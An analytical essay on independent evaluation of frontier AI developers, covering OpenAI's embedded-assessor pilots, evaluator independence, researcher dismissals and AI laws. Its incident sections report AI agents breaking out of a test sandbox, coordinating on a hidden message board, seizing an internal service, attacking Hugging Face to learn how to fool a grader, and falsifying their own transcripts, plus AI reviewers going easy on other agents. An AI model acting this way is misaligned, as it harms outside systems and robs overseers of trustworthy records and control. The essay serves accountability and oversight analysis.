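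Under its terms, Transluce can examine unreleased models but can't tell the public what it finds about those that stay inside the company, even though internal use is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. The intended follow-up is more promising because it would cover how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A company should buy that kind of help, but it does less to hold the company to account than a report written for outsiders does.

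### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

Critics say that these pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio reported that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Formal documents record what a company decided, but messages may also show who objected and what they knew at the time.

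Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same charge. Tomek Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support them on the main point, because assessors could speak freely only to approved employees, which is less access than an employee would normally have.

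Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That omission is more serious than the lack of Slack. For example, all four could report excellent results even if nobody had checked whether OpenAI tested its models when its framework required it to.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

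This is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, and Apollo's access to training records is deeper than most outside evaluators have had. But the defence doesn't explain why OpenAI promised something else in September. The company now presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Zvi finds that claim plausible, and notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

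### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

METR had set out its own terms in October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let readers know where the company had limited access or redacted findings. Its proposal also included a broad survey of misalignment.

Anthropic's agreement comes closer to this. METR can examine incidents and company practices as well as models, and can publicly criticise redactions. The terms on staff contact are also generous, although it isn't clear whether METR can always speak to employees in private. One of the ideas under discussion that month was to have company staff observe evaluators, and an engineer is less likely to be candid with an observer in the room.

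OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first project with METR is narrower than the proposal. METR may choose its own priorities and run its own experiments, but only within one large training run. It can sample that run's checkpoints, monitoring records and the model's behaviour in training. This could uncover failures that OpenAI's tests missed, and a run of that size is a sensible place to start. But if METR found no problems, that would not be evidence about agents already at work elsewhere in the company. A broader examination of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

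Apollo Research made a related request in a post of 1 October, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, saying that evaluators need persistent as well as deep access to check the claims in a safety case. OpenAI gave Apollo access for four months. A claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use needs checking again whenever the company deploys a new model internally, which can happen several times in the year after the evaluators leave.

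Neither company has publicly promised a deadline for completing redactions, so METR's request for timely publication is the hardest of its terms for outsiders to check. An evaluator with the right to publish a warning about an internal model can still be negotiating over the wording while the company uses that model to build the next one.

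## Investigating an incident after it has happened

Evaluators who already work inside a company can start examining an incident the same day. OpenAI didn't promise anyone that kind of access until September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The outsiders who investigated the break-in had to agree terms after it was over, before they could start.

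Investigators need to preserve the records before anyone cleans up, establish the order of events, read the transcripts or a fair sample of them, interview staff, and test rival explanations. They then need to publish their findings and state what they did not see. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones, because investigators cannot properly test an explanation when large parts of the record are missing.

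### From the first warning to disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
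| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
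| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

The most damaging delay came before the attack. On-call staff knew about the message board two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

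OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection within a day of finding it. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed it as quickly if nobody else had noticed.

Neither company could easily have solved the case alone. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the name of an OpenAI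 server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what OpenAI allowed them to examine. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test itself had contributed.

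OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out the first message boards in May and the week after the attack, when agents got further into OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access there. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes, so the investigators could not assess the decision to let the June test continue.

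METR took no fee, but the team used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The confidential version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

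As with METR's Frontier Risk Report, concern about future cooperation affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though the investigators stand by their findings.

### Checking that the record was complete

The original plan was for two days on site, but the investigators spent six, over three visits, and the extra visits changed what they found.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate what was missing, the investigators took random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the matching transcript for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found a match for a quarter of them.

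For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The selection rule was simpler this time and covered the ExploitGym runs that had touched the main message board during the incident. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. Any inquiry that relies on a company's selection of records should include a check like this, because it can expose a large gap in the records without anyone having to accuse the company of hiding something.

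The fuller record showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They would have missed the falsification if they had stopped after the planned two days.

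The investigators did not have access to all the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 6 July, the new version started without the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no board messages from the ten days leading up to it. They also estimate that they were missing up to a tenth of the relevant activity from the main period.

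The transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen the time, then tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. The timeline is accurate enough to show how the attack spread, but not always which of two agents acted first.

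### Why AI read the transcripts

The investigators had six days on site, and most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly two billion words, which would take one person more than 60 years to read full time at 250 words a minute.

The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, deception of people and attempts to alert someone. The agents rated the passages they found, and the investigators read a selection. The investigators say they could not have completed the inquiry in the time available without this help. They also say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

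One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, so people could check only part of it.

The AI reviewers' leniency towards other agents was a subtler problem. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it.

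GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because it had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could have estimated roughly how much it missed by having another developer's model reread even a small sample, or by testing GPT-5.6 Sol with planted cases of deception.

### What the agents were after

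In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. In its August report, OpenAI similarly describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. In the researchers' account, these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers by other means, but expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained like that. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

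The evidence for this motive is decent but not conclusive. AI reviewers examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found interest in the grader in 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When the reviewers had to choose a main motive, they chose the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

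How a company can prevent such incidents depends on what the agents are looking for. If they are looking only for answers, the company can make incidents less likely by keeping answers off the internet. That would do little to stop agents from trying to learn how the company checks their work and how to deceive the checker.

The two accounts conflict more directly on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they believed those transcripts were the real record. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report settles this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.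 Exchanging drafts would probably have exposed the contradiction in time for someone to explain it.

They agree on most other points. Both attribute the attack mainly to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. The outside investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

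Both also blame the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. That is strong evidence of a link, but agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board, and hard tasks probably kept them working longer. To separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of working time, someone would have to give agents impossible tasks with short time limits and solvable tasks with long ones.

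### Explanations that outsiders could not test

The investigators could not run such experiments on the main model. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with records of what the model had done and no way to test what it would have done under other conditions.

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. It found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in forbidden ways, and that this behaviour increased during at least one of the training runs behind the model. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that independent researchers investigating an incident look for this kind of cause and judge whether the developer's fixes address it. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For the July attack, readers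 have only OpenAI's account of the cause, which is what matters most for preventing a repeat.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be right, but staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts is more reassuring, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

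Early accounts of an incident will contain mistakes, so the work has to continue after publication. OpenAI updated its public report to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates them and makes them openly. Dated corrections also let a later investigator see what the company knew at each stage.

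### When the company decides whom to tell

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so it could warn the public without waiting for OpenAI. A victim that relies on the developer for this information is in a much weaker position. For example, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. The company responsible learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September, so the government had no chance to respond for at least two months.

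Part of the delay came from slow detection and part from the time the company took to report the incident. A reporting deadline would shorten only the second part. If the deadline is counted from when the company learns of an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly may learn of it late and still comply. A reporting rule therefore needs minimum standards for monitoring and a duty to keep records long enough for someone else to check when the company could have known.

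### The comparison with air accidents

Aviation has dealt with many of these problems by law. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board decides what to investigate and can compel companies to hand over evidence. It still uses experts from the airline and manufacturer, but it directs their work.

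The investigators at OpenAI had none of these powers. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records that would have given them more confidence in the result. OpenAI first chose to proceed with the existing data because assembling more would take substantial time, but it provided a nearly complete set of transcripts less than two weeks later. OpenAI cooperated more than the agreement required, but another company could have refused to provide the records and still announced an independent inquiry.

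Air accident investigators also work separately from those who assign blame. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and US law keeps the safety board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. AI companies have no such protection. OpenAI says it hired CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped validate its findings, to help its outside lawyers. Companies often do this after a security breach, and it can help keep the work confidential if someone sues. Official investigations and lawsuits may obtain more evidence, but they give staff less reason to speak freely.

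Compulsory reporting would miss more AI incidents than crashes, because a crash is hard to hide, whereas an agent can enter a computer system without anyone noticing. AI investigators also need to protect details that could help criminals repeat an attack. But a standing body could handle that material confidentially and compare the July attack with the other tests that reached real systems in 2026. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the outside investigators could not consider whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

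## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they check

An AI evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks not being hired again by the company it reviewed, a risk that a public accident board does not face. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries experts, according to CNA. An evaluator that wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their findings, perhaps unconsciously.

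| What the company can do | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the evaluator | A shared fund, an insurer or a government pays | Somebody has to collect the money and decide who gets it |
| Choose the evaluator | An outside body assigns one | The evaluator may know less about the company's systems |
| Decline to renew the contract | A fixed term that the company can't cut short, then a compulsory change of evaluator | What the evaluator has learned about the company goes to waste |
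| Limit access | Minimum access agreed in advance; evaluators treat an unjustified refusal as a bad sign | More risk of leaks, and disputes over which refusals are justified |
| Hire the evaluator's staff later | A waiting period before they can move | Fewer experts will want to become evaluators |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on these remedies comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year and report their measurements to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant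 cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

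Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new incentives. *Unique study reduces pollution in India while calling conventional auditing markets into question* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but audits under the old rules cited only 7%.

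The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28% and reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, with plants paying a fixed fee.

Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them would achieve alone. They think the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe the auditor it has been assigned. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business.

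### Few clients and few experts

Randomly assigning evaluators would be much harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants with standard equipment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of them specialise. A lottery could send experts on deception to assess a biological risk. An outside body could instead choose a suitable evaluator, which would at least take the choice away from the company.

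Repeating a sample of the work transfers better to AI. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, which doesn't change between visits as a factory's emissions do. This would catch careless or invented results. It would help less with judgements such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, because there is no agreed measurement to compare them with. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even push them towards questions that are easy to check.

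Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or cut off its electricity. If an AI company faces no penalty for a bad result, a more honest evaluator may better inform the public without affecting what the company does.

Accounting rules on independence are also suited to a larger market. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator with four clients paying equal fees would get 25% of its fees from each, and it would need at least seven such clients to bring each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work to spread their income.

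A long waiting period before people move between companies and evaluators would exclude many of those who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which someone who has recently left an AI company can work on a narrow technical part of an audit but can't lead one. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose theirs. This is sensible, partly because former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly.

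### Arthur Andersen and Accenture

An evaluator that sells other services to a company can lose much more than its evaluation fee if it upsets the company. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Limiting each client's share of Andersen's total revenue might not have helped, because Andersen was a global firm with many other clients, and the staff who dealt with Enron had far more to lose than the firm as a whole. US law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit.

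Accenture's evaluation work for Anthropic raises a similar concern. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

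Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may well pass this test. But the test doesn't cover whether the evaluator profits when the company does well. Andersen sold services to Enron, whereas Accenture does business alongside Anthropic, so a damaging report could reduce Accenture's sales.

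In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, some evaluators argued that nobody should assess an AI company from the inside while also doing substantial other business with it. These evaluators may gain work if the rule is adopted, but it is still a good rule, and accountants are already subject to a version of it. However, it would exclude some of the large firms that could expand outside evaluation fastest. A company that can't find another evaluator could at least publish the value of its other business with the firm and keep the evaluation staff's pay and promotion separate from that business.

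### METR's donors and its free access

METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging companies for its work. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Its income comes largely from donations, which reached $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, CNBC reported. Donor funding makes it easier for METR to reject a company's terms, because it can still pay its staff if the work falls through.

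Donors can also change their minds or have interests in AI companies, so an evaluator should name its large donors. But donations don't depend on whether a particular company is satisfied, which makes them much safer than fees. The alternative for many evaluators is private investment. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors expect a company to grow, and an evaluator that grows by selling to AI developers may end up with clients it can't afford to lose.

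METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, because only the developer can grant it. METR could probably have afforded to pay for the $400,000 of free model use in the Hugging Face inquiry, which equalled only about 3% of its 2024 donations. But paying would not remove a developer's power to refuse access next time. Removing that power would take a contract with a guaranteed term or a legal right of access.

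### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

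The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs. In September, its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni identified as Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

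OpenAI says the dismissed researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, refers to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter left out. The company didn't describe the breach, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

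The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets first.

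Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and METR has since hired him. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

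The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it may hold evidence it can't easily publish. But staff can't learn what they're allowed to share from a dismissal the company won't explain. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, evaluators will hear less from the people who know most, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

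The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with evaluators, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. That did not happen, and OpenAI signed four agreements in November. Their letter also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* called those rules a key early test. Apollo Research's list of pre-approved employees is only a partial answer.

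### Protecting staff and outside researchers

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report wrongdoing to the authorities or, in some cases, to their managers, so a conversation with a private evaluator may not be covered. A company could fix much of this by contract, naming the evaluator as someone to whom staff may report safety concerns and specifying what staff must still keep secret. It could also let an independent person review any dismissal of an employee who had recently worked with an evaluator. The review would slow the process and expose some personnel matters to an outsider, but it would give others a reason to trust the outcome.

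To protect evaluators, Koivula and Tlaie propose giving them a channel to report attempts to interfere with their work and penalizing companies that retaliate.

Independent researchers who have no contract with a company may have to break its terms of use to test whether it notices someone spreading a harmful project across several accounts. If they ask for permission first, the company may treat those accounts differently and spoil the test, but researchers who go ahead without permission may lose the accounts or face legal action.

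Many speakers at a 2024 workshop run by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence wanted legal "safe harbours" for independent evaluators, Freedom to Tinker reported. Software security has established ways to report flaws, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that in AI it wasn't clear whom to tell when a flaw affected both a model's developer and other companies using the model. Brundage and colleagues would protect only good-faith researchers who follow established practices. That condition is necessary because a criminal could otherwise claim afterwards that an attack was research.

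### Shared funds, levies and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have to rotate after a set period.

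This should be enough money. Even $10 million would pay for up to ten audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, since each costs $1 million or more. Finding enough qualified people to do them would be harder. With a voluntary fund, a company that dislikes its evaluator can also stop contributing. Collecting contributions several years in advance would help, as would barring companies from voting on who assesses them.

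Koivula and Tlaie take encouragement from the TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But factory owners had a strong interest in honest inspections because they stood to lose their factories in an explosion. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could instead fall on people who have no connection to its developer.

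A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, but it would require legislation, and evaluators paid by the government could come under political pressure instead. An insurer has good reason to want accurate assessments, since it pays when it underestimates a risk. It has much less reason to care about harms for which nobody can successfully claim, or about a catastrophe so large that it couldn't pay anyway. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want stronger liability laws alongside insurance. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

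### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Any fund or government that assigns evaluators needs to know who is qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent organisations to verify whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Several US states have begun acting on the idea, and California is setting up a register of AI auditors.

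Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their certificates for cheating, yet false reports were routine until somebody checked the readings. An accreditation scheme that examines only an evaluator's qualifications would probably fail in the same way.

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that decides who may audit US public companies and inspects, investigates and fines auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

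The difficulty is again the shortage of experts. A supervisor needs people who understand the work as well as the evaluators do, and it would have to hire many of them from the same small organisations, such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it hired less specialised people, it might rely on checklists that go out of date within a few months, and small evaluators could spend more time on paperwork than on tests.

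It would be better to start with a small team that repeats a sample of published evaluations and reports how often the results hold up. The team wouldn't need the power to license anyone, but developers would have to keep the tested models and give the team access to them. Lead evaluators could also sign their reports by name. Signing would cost almost nothing, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that it improved financial audits.

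## Giving findings legal and public force

A company can carry on as before after a damning evaluation unless a law, a court or its customers penalize it for doing so. The force of a finding depends on who must test, who checks the tests, who sees the result and what a bad result can lead to. Most of the American state laws passed so far rely on the company's own tests.

| Arrangement | Who must test | Who checks | Who sees the result | What a bad result can lead to |
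|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission; sometimes the public, in summary | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, under their own published framework | No compulsory outside check | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, for breaking the law or the framework |
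| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | No compulsory outside audit | Much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | A state-designated verifier, if a company hires one | The company; the state sees the verifier's methods | A court may weigh the audit as evidence |
| China's rules on generative AI | Companies offering services to the public | The internet regulator | The regulator | No permission to launch |
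| FRONTIER Act, a US bill (July 2026 version) | Large developers | A yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the very largest | The government; the public, after redaction | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, attack them as an adversary would, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't require outsiders to do any of the testing.

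That duty comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Because so few people do this work full time, companies could use the second exception fairly often.

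After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The written terms are generous, but this access comes too late to affect the decision to release.

The European Commission can go further than a private evaluator. If a company's answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These fines also apply to a company that refuses this access or gives misleading answers.

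### American state laws

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how far outsiders took part in testing, but they may report that none did. Because the penalties apply to breaking the company's own framework, a company that promises less runs less legal risk. That gives every developer a reason to replace firm promises with looser ones, as Anthropic did in February.

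California's law also has a gap in its incident reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether the law required a report would depend on how one interpreted the deception category.

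New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual audit, which the other two laws do not.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed together, CIO Dive reported. According to its summary, SB 813 deals with organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. In the version of AB 1405 that CalMatters describes, the state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

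Neither law makes auditing compulsory. Under the text of SB 813 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier to develop or deploy AI. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the legislature dropped that plan.

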